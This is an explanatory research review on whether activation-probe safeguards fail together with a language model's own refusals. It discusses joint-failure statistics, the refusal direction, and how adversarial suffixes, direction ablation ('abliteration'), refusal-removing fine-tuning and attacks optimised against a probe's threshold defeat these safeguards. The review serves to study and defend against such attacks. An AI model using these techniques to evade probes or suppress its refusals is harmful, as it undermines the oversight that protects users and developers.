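# Whether activation probes fail together with the protected model's own refusals

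## What does it mean for a probe and a refusal to fail together?

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a large language model's internal state and estimates whether a request is harmful. Developers use probes as a second safeguard behind the model's own refusals, and both Google and Anthropic have built them for their products. A probe's usefulness as a second safeguard depends on which harmful requests it misses. A probe that misses one harmful request in ten is very useful if it catches most of the ones the model would have answered, but much less useful if its misses are concentrated among them.

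Models learn to refuse through refusal training, in which developers show them many harmful requests paired with replies that decline them. This works well on plainly worded requests and less well against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. A jailbreak might wrap the request in a role-play or scatter it through computer code. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) gives this weakness as the reason for monitoring requests by other means. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, systems that combine safety-trained models with filters and monitors are increasingly common, but attackers still succeed at a high rate.

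### What a probe reads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a vector for each token, a long list of numbers called an activation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how these vectors build up. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its result back. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Layers pass information to each other only through this stream, and what an early layer writes stays available to later ones unless one of them removes it.

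A linear probe turns one of these vectors into a single number:

score = w·x + b

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in x by its weight, sums the results, and adds b to get a score. It flags the request if the score exceeds a threshold. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far x lies along it. Training finds a w and b that separate examples labelled harmful from those labelled harmless.

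The main attraction of a probe is that it adds little computation, since the model has already computed x while answering. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A text classifier, a separate model that judges the text without seeing the protected model's activations, needs about 8 billion even with only 4 billion parameters.

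A jailbreak changes what the network computes from a request, and the probe reads the results of that computation. A prompt that makes the activations resemble those of a harmless request could therefore both stop the model from refusing and keep the probe from detecting the harmful request.

### Measuring a probe by itself

Researchers usually summarise a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC covers every possible threshold, but a probe in use has only one, which must be strict because nearly all traffic is harmless. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe flags about 10,000 harmless requests a day, or 100 for every harmful request.

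Developers set their thresholds to keep false alarms rare. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier generation of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic, and that even this rate limited how far the company could deploy them. To compare classifiers, they set each one's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in a public chatbot dataset. Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

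At thresholds like these, AUROC can be a poor guide. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, compared two ways of fitting a linear probe across twelve small models. Their average AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.982 and 0.975, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, one caught 80% of the harmful requests and the other 71%. ShieldGemma, a 9-billion-parameter text classifier, had an AUROC of 0.94 on the same test but caught only 30%. The requests in that test were plainly worded, so the results don't show how well these methods detect jailbreaks.

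The probes in *Before the Last Token* (2026) missed a substantial share of disguised harmful requests and already flagged some harmless requests that touched on dangerous subjects. Lowering the threshold would have caught some of the disguised requests they missed, but it would also have flagged more harmless ones.

### Counting joint failures

A probe and a refusal fail together when the same prompt gets past both. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) stresses this point because the obvious experiment does not test for it. An attacker may find one wording that makes the model comply and another that hides the same request from the probe. Both safeguards then look vulnerable on that request, although neither wording gets past both.

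For a single harmful prompt there are four possible outcomes:

| | Probe flags the prompt | Probe misses the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Model refuses** | Both safeguards work | Only the refusal protects |
| **Model complies** | Only the probe protects | Joint failure |

To fill in the table, a tester has to record the probe's output without letting it block any prompts. Otherwise the tester can't tell whether the model would have answered the prompts that the probe blocked.

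In a hypothetical test of 1,000 disguised harmful requests, the model complies with 200 and the probe misses 100. If the failures are independent, the probe misses 10% of the requests the model complied with, the same rate as for those the model refused, and 20 requests get past both. With the same totals, the probe could instead miss 40% of the requests the model complied with, and 80 would get past both.

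| Outcome | Independent failures | Probe misses 40% of the requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses, probe flags | 720 | 780 |
| Model refuses, probe misses | 80 | 20 |
| Model complies, probe flags | 180 | 120 |
| Model complies, probe misses (joint failure) | 20 | 80 |

In both columns, the model complies with 20% of harmful requests and the probe misses 10%, so testing the two safeguards separately would give identical results. Yet one pair lets through four times as many harmful requests as the other.

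The conditional miss rate distinguishes the two cases. It is the share of harmful requests that the probe misses among those the model complied with, and it is 10% in the independent case and 40% in the other. Without a probe, 200 harmful requests get an answer. Adding one reduces that number by 200 × (1 − conditional miss rate), which is 180 in the independent case and 120 in the other. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the same expression for any second safeguard. Overlap reduces the benefit, but a probe with a conditional miss rate of 40% still stops 60% of the harmful requests the model would have answered.

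The probe's overall miss rate limits how many of the requests that the model fails to refuse can also get past the probe, but the limit is often loose. In the example, the probe misses 100 requests in all, so it misses at most half of the 200 that the model fails to refuse. If better refusal training cut the 200 to 50, all 50 could be among the probe's 100 misses, and the same probe might add nothing. The better the refusals are, the less we can infer from the probe's overall miss rate about how much protection it adds.

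Some researchers report a correlation instead. If the model complies at rate p and the probe misses at rate q, the joint failure rate is

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

where ρ is the correlation between the two failures. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.1 the square root is 0.12, so independence (ρ = 0) gives 2% and ρ = 0.5 gives the 8% of the second column. The drawback is that ρ can reach 1 only when the two rates are equal. Here its maximum is 0.67, which makes it awkward for comparing one pair of safeguards with another.

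Yang (2026) measured gaps of this size in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, which used 560 actions that should be stopped to test safeguards that decide whether an AI agent may carry out a proposed action. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%, so each judge missed about half of what the other let through. A layer of fixed text-matching rules was weaker alone, missing 13.4%, but it missed only about one in eight of the actions that got past a judge. Adding more rules cut that layer's own misses by a fifth but caught none of the actions that three judges had all missed, so improving a safeguard's solo score did not reliably help either.

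A high block rate can mislead in the same way. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a probe on Llama-2, an openly available model that refuses readily, and the probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts. But attack outcomes were almost the same with the probe as without it (a correlation of 0.965), because the model would have refused most of the blocked prompts anyway.

A detector can fail independently of the model and still perform poorly. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examines detectors for prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material a model reads. Attacks that two production detectors missed succeeded 39 to 44% of the time, and attacks they caught succeeded 37 to 46% of the time, which is close to what independence would produce. But the detectors caught only about a third of the attacks that worked. Their conditional miss rate was high because they missed most attacks of every kind.

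### How pooling misleads

When two safeguards fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, the cause can be a shared flaw, or it can be that the data mixes different kinds of request. For example, suppose there are two families of disguised requests, and failures are independent within each. In the easy family, the model complies with 1% of requests and the probe misses 1%. In the hard family, both rates are 50%. When the families are pooled, the joint failure rate is higher than the product of the two overall failure rates.

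| | Model complies | Probe misses | Joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy family | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard family | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Equal mixture | 25.5% | 25.5% | 12.5% |

Multiplying the pooled rates gives an expected joint failure rate of 0.255 × 0.255, or 6.5%. The true rate is 12.5%, almost double, even though the only connection between the two safeguards is that both miss more often on the same family. The pooled conditional miss rate is 49%, which is far from the easy family's 1% and close to the hard family's 50% only by coincidence.

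Let f be the chance that the model complies with a given request and g the chance that the probe misses it, and suppose the two failures are independent for that request. The joint failure rate over a collection of requests is the average of f × g, which equals the product of their averages plus their covariance. In the example, the covariance is 0.245², or 6 percentage points, which accounts for the entire gap. Pooling can also make the pair look more complementary than it is within either family. This happens when the model is weak on one family and the probe on another, because the covariance is then negative.

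This reasoning comes from software engineering, where several teams would write the same program separately in the hope that their mistakes would differ. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modelled how such versions come to fail on the same inputs. Their central idea, according to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, is that some inputs are harder than others for whatever program a team writes. *Modelling software design diversity*, a later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, concluded that the versions cannot be assumed to fail independently. Assessors therefore have to measure how dependent the failures are in each system, which the review describes as hard.

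A probe's conditional miss rate is therefore specific to a particular kind of jailbreak. A single figure for a mixed test set depends on the mix of jailbreaks, and in deployment the attacker chooses that mix. An attacker who discovers the hard family in the example will send only those jailbreaks, raising the joint failure rate from 12.5% to 25% with no change to the model or the probe.

### Three causes

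A probe and a refusal can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. This can happen because both rely on the same internal signal, because the same inputs are hard for both, or because an attacker targets both. These causes require different remedies, but the failure counts alone don't show which one is responsible.

The worry about probes is that they and the model's refusals depend on **a shared internal signal**. Suppose the model's refusal depends on some quantity in the residual stream, such as the position along a "refusal direction", and the probe has learned to read that same quantity. Any prompt that lowers it then defeats both. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that successful jailbreaks suppress a signal of harmfulness, a signal of refusal, or both. If a jailbreak suppresses only one, a probe that reads only the other would still work.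 To test for this cause, researchers can change the activations directly and see whether the refusal and the probe's score move together. If they do, a remedy is to train the probe on a different signal, or to use a text classifier, which does not read the manipulated activations.

**Shared hard inputs** can make a probe and a refusal fail on the same requests without a common mechanism. A request in a rare language, or one that differs from a legitimate question only in its purpose, may get past the refusal for one reason and the probe for another. A text classifier might well miss it too, so moving to a separate network would help less. The effect can be large. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a weakly protected open model, and recorded which of 100 harmful requests got through each. Excluding pairs with a separate guard model, which blocked nearly everything,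 the failures of any two safeguards had an average correlation of 0.585. Controlling for how readily the unprotected model complied with each request reduced this to 0.171, a drop of 71%. On Llama-2 the drop was only 34%.

Those percentages do not apply directly to a probe and a refusal. Every success in that experiment required the model to comply, so its refusals were already part of each measurement, and the experiment measured difficulty by the model's own willingness to answer. Yang had a related problem with the AI judges. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of their overlap, depending on how difficulty and misses were defined. The rest may reflect a shared mechanism, or only an imperfect measure of difficulty.

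**An attacker who targets both the probe and the refusal** can create joint failures that no fixed test set contains. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave an automated attack the probe's threshold and had it search for prompts that scored below it but still got the model to answer. The probe, which had an AUROC of 0.933, blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests but none of the 300 prompts the search produced. They also attacked the probe combined with a system prompt that urges the model to refuse. Based on which requests got past both safeguards when each was attacked separately, the expected success rate against the combination was 67%, but the actual rate was 76%.

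Low overlap on a fixed set of prompts is therefore weak evidence that the two safeguards will fail separately against a determined attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed advise treating a measurement made with a weaker attacker as an upper limit on how differently two safeguards fail. Even the favourable column of the worked example contains 20 prompts that get past both safeguards, and an attacker who finds one of them can try its wording on other requests.

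## How does a model refuse, and why might a probe read the same signal?

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that each of 13 open chat models had one direction in activation space that largely controlled whether it refused. They identified this direction by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests. Researchers train probes to detect harmful requests by making the same comparison, so a probe might read the same signal that controls refusal.

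### Finding the refusal direction

A chat model receives each request inside a template, whose special tokens mark where the user's turn starts and ends. The post-instruction tokens are the template tokens between the end of the request and the start of the reply. They are identical for every request, so their activations differ between requests only because the model has carried information forward from earlier tokens. The model also predicts the first word of its reply from the last of these tokens, so they are a natural place to look for a decision to refuse.

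Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. The harmful instructions came from public test sets such as AdvBench, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks such as rewriting a sentence. For every layer and every post-instruction token, they averaged the activations over each set and subtracted one average from the other:

r = μ − ν

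Here μ is the average activation on harmful instructions and ν is the average on harmless ones. The vector r points from the harmless average to the harmful one, and its length is the distance between them.

This gave one candidate vector for each combination of layer and token. To choose among them, the researchers used another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions, and estimated how likely the model was to refuse from the probability of words that usually open a refusal, such as "I cannot". They discarded candidates that did not cause refusals when added, or that noticeably changed the model's output on harmless instructions when removed. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a vector might encode only the first word of a refusal. They chose the remaining candidate whose removal reduced refusals most.

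### Removing and adding the direction

Ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along the chosen direction:

x′ = x − (r̂·x)r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and r̂·x measures how far the activation extends along it. Everything perpendicular to r̂ stays the same. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and token, so the direction could not reappear later in the network. To test the opposite effect, they added r to the activations of every token at the layer where they had found it:

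x′ = x + r

The models came from five families and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals, and the models produced content that a separate classifier judged unsafe. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

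The ablation left most other abilities intact. Arditi and colleagues also built it into the weights, which produces an abliterated model. Llama-3 70B edited this way scored 79.8% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 79.9% before the edit.

But this direction does not account for every refusal. After the same edit, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests in another benchmark when it had no system prompt, but to only 22.6% when it had its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. The edited model could no longer write the refusal direction, so something else must have prevented harmful answers to the other requests.

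The basic result has held up in later work. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) repeated both interventions and found the same effects. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) extended the finding to Mamba, a language model built without attention, the mechanism that most models use to pass information between tokens. The experimenters mapped Mamba's refusal direction into Mistral, a conventional model, and removed it there. Attacks on Mistral then succeeded 60% of the time, versus 27% when they removed a random direction. Arditi and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to the most capable proprietary models, which they did not test.

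### How adversarial suffixes suppress the direction

Ablation requires access to the model's internals, but some prompts have a similar effect. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually meaningless to humans, that makes a model comply when an attacker appends it to a harmful request. Arditi and colleagues examined one such suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat. They took 128 harmful instructions that the model normally refused and ran each one alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length.

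For each run, they measured the cosine similarity between the activation at the last token and the refusal direction, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity was high for the unchanged instructions and stayed high with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to roughly the level of harmless instructions.

To find the components responsible, Arditi and colleagues selected the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction at the last token. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. These eight normally attended mainly to the harmful instruction. When the adversarial suffix was present, their attention shifted to the suffix, and their contribution to the refusal direction dropped. The harmful words were still in the prompt, but the heads carried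 less information from them to the last token, where the reply begins. A probe that reads the last token depends on the same transfer of information.

One suffix on one small model is weak evidence, but two larger studies support the finding. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) studied 10,000 suffixes on each of four models. The further a suffix pushed the activations away from the refusal direction, the more likely it was to work on requests other than the one it was made for. This push was the strongest predictor tested on three of the models. On the fourth, Vicuna, how strongly the original request had expressed the refusal direction mattered more.

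The shift of attention also appears to be general. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) analysed more than 1,000 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B. In successful attacks, most of the information reaching the post-instruction tokens came from the suffix, and little came from the harmful instruction. Blocking the flow from the suffix to those tokens made the attacks almost always fail. Both studies used suffixes from the same automated method, so their results may not apply to jailbreaks that rely on role-play or rewording.

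### Harm and refusal share the same labels

The subtraction that produced the refusal direction used only the labels "harmful" and "harmless". The same vector can therefore serve as a harmfulness probe:

score = r·x − r·(μ + ν)/2

The score is positive when an activation is closer to the harmful average than to the harmless one. Other training methods choose the weights differently, but they can learn from the same examples.

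Those examples rarely show whether a direction represents harm or refusal. A safety-trained model refuses nearly every plainly worded harmful request and answers nearly every harmless one, so almost all the data falls in two of the four possible cells:

| | Model refuses | Model complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Nearly all harmful training examples | Successful jailbreaks |
| **Harmless request** | Mistaken refusals | Nearly all harmless training examples |

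Arditi and colleagues matched harm and refusal even more closely in their validation and test sets by dropping harmful instructions that the model seemed likely to answer and harmless ones that it seemed likely to refuse. That was reasonable for a study of refusal, but the filtered data can't be used to distinguish a harm signal from a refusal signal. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) still uses the basic method, deriving its refusal direction from 450 harmful AdvBench prompts and 450 harmless Alpaca prompts.

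Researchers disagree on what to call the resulting vector. Ball and colleagues describe it as capturing the model's "internal representation of harmfulness". *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) at one point calls it the "harmfulness direction". Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger". The yoga example is ambiguous too, because adding the vector may have made the model treat yoga as harmful, or it may have triggered a refusal that the model then gave a reason for.

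A simple model shows why this matters for a probe. Suppose the activations contain a harm signal h and a refusal signal s, and both average 1 on harmful training requests and 0 on harmless ones. A probe combines them with weights a and c:

score = a·h + c·s, where a + c = 1

Whatever the weights, the score averages 1 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones. If a jailbreak leaves h at 1 but lowers s to 0, the score becomes a, the weight on h. With a threshold of 0.5, a probe with a = 0.8 flags the jailbreak and a probe with a = 0.2 misses it. Both probes could do well on a test that contains only plainly worded requests.

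Training tends to give more weight to the less noisy signal. Suppose the noise in the two signals is independent and normally distributed, with twice the standard deviation in the harm signal. The most accurate linear probe then gives refusal four times as much weight as harm, so a = 0.2. This probe misses the jailbreak even though its training labels were all correct and the harm signal is still at full strength.

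A harmfulness probe has not necessarily learned the refusal direction, so researchers need to test what it has learned. Arditi and colleagues chose their vector because it changed the model's behaviour, whereas researchers usually choose a probe because its scores match the labels. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) acknowledges that the evidence for its own probe is only correlational.

### What trained probes pick up

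One way to test whether a probe detects harm or refusal is to give it questions that a model declines for reasons other than harm. For example, a model might decline a question about a fictional person because it has no answer. A probe that detects refusal should flag such questions, while one that detects only harm should not.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of matched prompts for this kind of comparison. Each set paired a harmful request with a harmless one, and an unanswerable question with an answerable one. All six models in the study refused the harmful requests and the unanswerable questions, and answered the others.

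The researchers trained a probe that separated the harmful requests from their harmless counterparts with 82 to 86% accuracy. Without further training, it separated the unanswerable questions from the answerable ones with 80 to 86% accuracy. A probe that had learned to detect only harm should have scored close to 50%. Some of the unanswerable questions asked for things like personal contact details, so apparent harm may explain part of the result. But the probe was about as accurate on questions the models declined for lack of knowledge as on the harmful requests it was trained to detect, which suggests that it had learned a good deal about refusal.

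The transfer was much weaker in the other direction. A probe trained on the unanswerable questions and their counterparts separated harmful from harmless requests with only 58 to 63% accuracy. The two kinds of refusal evidently share a large component but are not the same.

If a probe reads a model's refusal signal, prompts it scores low should be more likely to get an answer. *Refusal Before Decoding* (Collu, Conte and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts selected for a low score on a probe trained on refusal tended to get past refusal, although the score made little difference on the two smaller of the three models tested.

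A more direct test is to run probes on jailbreaks that have already worked. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Yeo and colleagues used it to find a small group of features that strongly influenced refusal. These features were most active on the template tokens at the end of the prompt, the same region where Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction.

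They then trained two probes on the same plainly worded harmful and harmless requests. One probe read the whole activation and the other read only the refusal features. The test set contained plainly worded harmful requests and disguised ones that the model had answered.

| Probe and model | Plain harmful requests flagged | Answered jailbreaks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation, Gemma | 85% | 48% |
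| Whole activation, Llama | 97% | 97% |
| Refusal features, Gemma | 88% | 15% |
| Refusal features, Llama | 83% | 34% |

The model answered every jailbreak in the last column, so the unflagged share is the conditional miss rate. The probe that read only refusal features missed 85% of these jailbreaks on Gemma and 66% on Llama. This is the feared joint failure, in which the jailbreak suppresses refusal and a probe tied to refusal misses most of the successful attacks. Yeo and colleagues wanted a probe that tracks refusal, so they counted these misses as correct answers.

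The probe that read the whole activation was trained on identical labels but had conditional miss rates of 52% on Gemma and 3% on Llama. Training on data that confounds harm with refusal therefore does not always produce a refusal detector. But the Llama figure is uncertain evidence, because the test contained no harmless requests and so could not reveal false alarms. A control probe that read random features flagged 99% of both kinds of request on Llama, so a probe can easily score well on this test without recognising harm.

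### More than one refusal direction

If refusal really depended on a single direction, it would be easy to calculate how removing it affects a linear probe. At the layer where the removal takes place, a probe with weights w loses

(r̂·x)(w·r̂)

from its score. The first factor is how strongly the prompt expressed the refusal direction, and the second is how far the probe's weights overlap with it. A probe whose weights are perpendicular to the refusal direction would lose nothing. This suggests a simple remedy, which is to build the probe so that it ignores that direction.

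Wollschläger and colleagues used an optimisation method to search for directions that control refusal, and found one perpendicular to the direction obtained by subtracting averages. Ablating either one reduced how strongly later layers expressed the other. Two directions can be perpendicular at one layer and still affect each other, because the layers that follow combine their inputs non-linearly.

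They also found that refusal occupies a larger region of activation space than a single line. A refusal cone is the set of all vectors of the form

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero

where the vectors b are perpendicular to one another. Every direction in the cone should control refusal: removing it makes the model answer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although control weakened as they added dimensions. In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported larger cones.

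Next, they looked for refusal directions that did not affect each other at any layer. They found several, and removing any one of them made the model answer harmful requests more often than removing a random direction did. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together weakened refusal further, and removing four or more had a greater effect than removing the original direction. Adversarial suffixes could also suppress at least one of them, so prompts as well as direct edits can affect these mechanisms.

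This is partly reassuring for probes, since a jailbreak might weaken one mechanism while the probe reads another. But Wollschläger and colleagues had to optimise for independence to find such directions. A probe trained in the usual way on harmful and harmless requests isn't optimised for independence, and may well rely on the direction that adversarial suffixes are known to suppress.

Refusals also vary with the reason for refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) derived separate directions for 11 categories of refusal in three models. The categories included hate speech, help with crimes, requests beyond the model's abilities, questions with missing information, and harmless requests that models refuse by mistake. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly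 perpendicular.

Despite these differences, steering with any of the directions had much the same effect. On Gemma, adding any of the 11 made the model refuse more than 90% of the prompts it should decline and more than 90% of those it should answer. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused. Some directions made it warn about safety or the law, while others made it say that it was not human or did not understand the question.

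Joad and colleagues tested ablation on a common pool of prompts that the models had refused. On Gemma, removing the refusal direction for any single category reversed at most 14% of those refusals, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 81%. Their analysis with sparse autoencoders suggests that the categories share a small core of refusal features and that each also has features of its own. This could explain the gap, because the mixed direction captures more of what the categories have in common.

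These results make it risky to use the angle between two safeguards' directions to judge whether they would fail together. A probe trained on hate speech and another trained on requests for help with crimes might have different weights and both still depend on the shared core. A jailbreak that suppressed the core could then lower both scores. Joad and colleagues measured how steering changes the model's replies, not how jailbreaks change probe scores, so their experiments don't show how often this happens.

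Training a probe on more kinds of harmful request would not solve the problem by itself. If the model refuses all of them, the harmful examples still have refusal in common. The training data would also need harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. Even then, the probe could learn to tell harm from refusal only if the activations contain a harm signal that remains when refusal is suppressed.

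## Is the judgement of harm stored apart from the decision to refuse?

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harm from refusal by collecting harmful requests that models answered and harmless ones that they refused. They compared the activations at two tokens of each prompt and concluded that the judgement of harm and the decision to refuse are separate signals, each strongest at a different token. If so, a jailbreak could suppress the refusal but leave a harm signal that a probe could detect.

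### Two tokens of the same prompt

Zhao and colleagues first observed that leaving out the chat template's post-instruction tokens made models refuse the same harmful requests much less often. This suggested that refusal forms at those tokens, at least in some cases.

They therefore compared the last instruction token with the final post-instruction token. Both positions have access to the whole request, because every token can draw on the tokens before it, but the model is further along in turning the request into a reply at the final post-instruction token.

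The researchers sorted plainly worded requests into four groups, according to whether each request was harmful and whether the model refused it. None of the requests used a jailbreak template. Two of the groups served as reference points: the harmful requests that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered. For any other request, the researchers measured which reference group its activation was closer to. One version of the measure is

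s = cos(x, μ_H) − cos(x, μ_A)

Here x is the activation, μ_H is the centre of the refused harmful group, and μ_A is the centre of the answered harmless group. A positive s means the activation is closer to the refused harmful requests.

The reference groups alone can't reveal what s measures, because harm and refusal coincide in both. The other two groups can, since the two explanations make opposite predictions about them:

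| Request | If activations group by harm | If activations group by refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

At the last instruction token, the activations tended to group by whether the request was harmful. At the final post-instruction token, they grouped by whether the model refused, so the activations for a harmful request the model had answered looked like those for an ordinary harmless one.

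Zhao and colleagues also checked all the post-instruction tokens and the three tokens before them. Averaged over the middle layers, the last instruction token was the only position where the activations placed both unusual groups according to harm in every model. A probe that reads even a token or two away may therefore pick up a different mixture of the harm and refusal signals.

The researchers note that the model may have misjudged the unusual requests, which would also explain the grouping at the post-instruction token. If it judged the harmful requests it answered to be harmless, and the harmless requests it refused to be harmful, then grouping by perceived harm would look the same as grouping by refusal. Observing more prompts would not distinguish the two explanations, so the researchers used steering.

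### The harmfulness direction

Zhao and colleagues obtained a harmfulness direction by subtracting the mean activation for harmless requests from the mean for harmful ones at the last instruction token. Arditi and colleagues had found the refusal direction with the same kind of subtraction, but at the post-instruction tokens.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the activations of harmless requests made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse them. But the two directions are quite different vectors. Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between them in Llama 2, according to the slides for the study.

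That low similarity is weak evidence of separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that perpendicular directions can still affect each other in later layers. The two directions also come from different tokens, and activations change from one token to the next for many reasons unrelated to harm.

The refusals don't separate the directions either, because they are as ambiguous as the refusal to discuss yoga. Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which making a request seem harmful would produce different words from simply triggering a refusal.

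### The reply-inversion test

To solve this, they asked the model whether a request could cause harm instead of asking it to carry the request out. The prompt states what a user wants, for example to make a cake, and then asks: "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'." A harmful request normally leads to words of refusal. With this prompt, it should instead lead to the agreeable word "Certainly", while a harmless request should lead to "No", which resembles a refusal.

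When asked whether baking a cake could cause harm, the model answers "No" without steering. It answers "Certainly" when the harmfulness direction is added, but still answers "No" when the refusal direction is added.

| Direction added | Ordinary harmless request | Could making a cake cause harm? |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model answers it | "No" |
| Harmfulness | The model refuses | "Certainly" |
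| Refusal | The model refuses | "No" |

The two directions have the same effect in the middle column and different effects in the last column. The harmfulness direction makes the model decline ordinary requests, so it cannot merely be promoting agreeable words.

The cake example leaves open whether the refusal direction affected the answer. In a second example from the slides, the model is asked whether a request to make a bomb could cause harm, and it answers "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "No", and so does adding the refusal direction. If the refusal direction made requests seem more harmful, adding it should have left the answer as "Certainly". Instead it pushed the model towards "No", even though that was the wrong answer.

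Zhao and colleagues describe these results as general tendencies. They infer that the refusal direction mainly carries a shallow signal to produce refusal words, while the harmfulness direction changes how the model judges the request.

### Is answering "No" a refusal?

When the researchers posted a summary on an online forum, a reader objected that the meaning of "refusal" had changed between experiments. The steering experiments counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "Sorry", while the inversion test counted the answer "No". But a model that says "No" has answered the question, not declined to answer it. On this view, the refusal direction had failed to produce a refusal, which casts some doubt on the claim that it controls refusal.

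The researchers confirmed that the "refusal rate" in the inversion test was the rate of "No" answers. They said the direction is called a "refusal direction" because it promotes words that express refusal in the given context, which may be shallower than a decision to decline. The reader asked what would happen if the prompt did not demand one of the two words. The researchers expected the model to sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes say something close to "No". They agreed it would be worth finding out whether models represent the general idea of declining to answer, or only the words that usually express it.

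The same ambiguity appears in earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, who counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". They also used a classifier to check whether the replies were harmful, so their results did not depend on wording alone. Still, a direction that scores well on a list of phrases may mostly be a direction for producing those phrases.

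The objection weakens the usual account of the refusal direction more than that of the harmfulness direction, whose effect on the answers does not depend on what counts as a refusal. Because "No" is a typical word of refusal, a strong push towards it could hide a weaker effect on perceived harm. Asking the model to answer with neutral labels such as "A" and "B" would remove this problem. The current test is good evidence that the two directions do different things, but it can't establish that the refusal direction contains no information about harm.

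### What jailbreaks and fine-tuning change

Zhao and colleagues next applied the closeness measure to jailbreaks. They call a prompt's position between the two reference groups the model's "belief". This position indicates perceived harm at the last instruction token and refusal at the post-instruction token. They tested adversarial suffixes, prompt templates and persuasion, which surrounds a harmful request with arguments for answering it.

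The refusal score was generally negative across the jailbreaks, meaning that the activations at the post-instruction token resembled those of harmless requests that the model answers. The harm score stayed high for some of the jailbreaks. These prompts seem to have suppressed the refusal without making the request look harmless. A second safeguard that reads the harm signal would help most in such cases.

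*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* claims in its abstract that models identify jailbroken prompts as harmful under "certain jailbreak methods", but one of the slides omits this limit. Chua and colleagues later found attacks that suppress the harm signal as well as the refusal.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, an attack on the weights that someone with a copy of an open model could carry out. They report that the models' behaviour reversed but the harm signal remained largely unchanged. The fine-tuning evidently altered how the models acted on their judgement of harm far more than the judgement itself.

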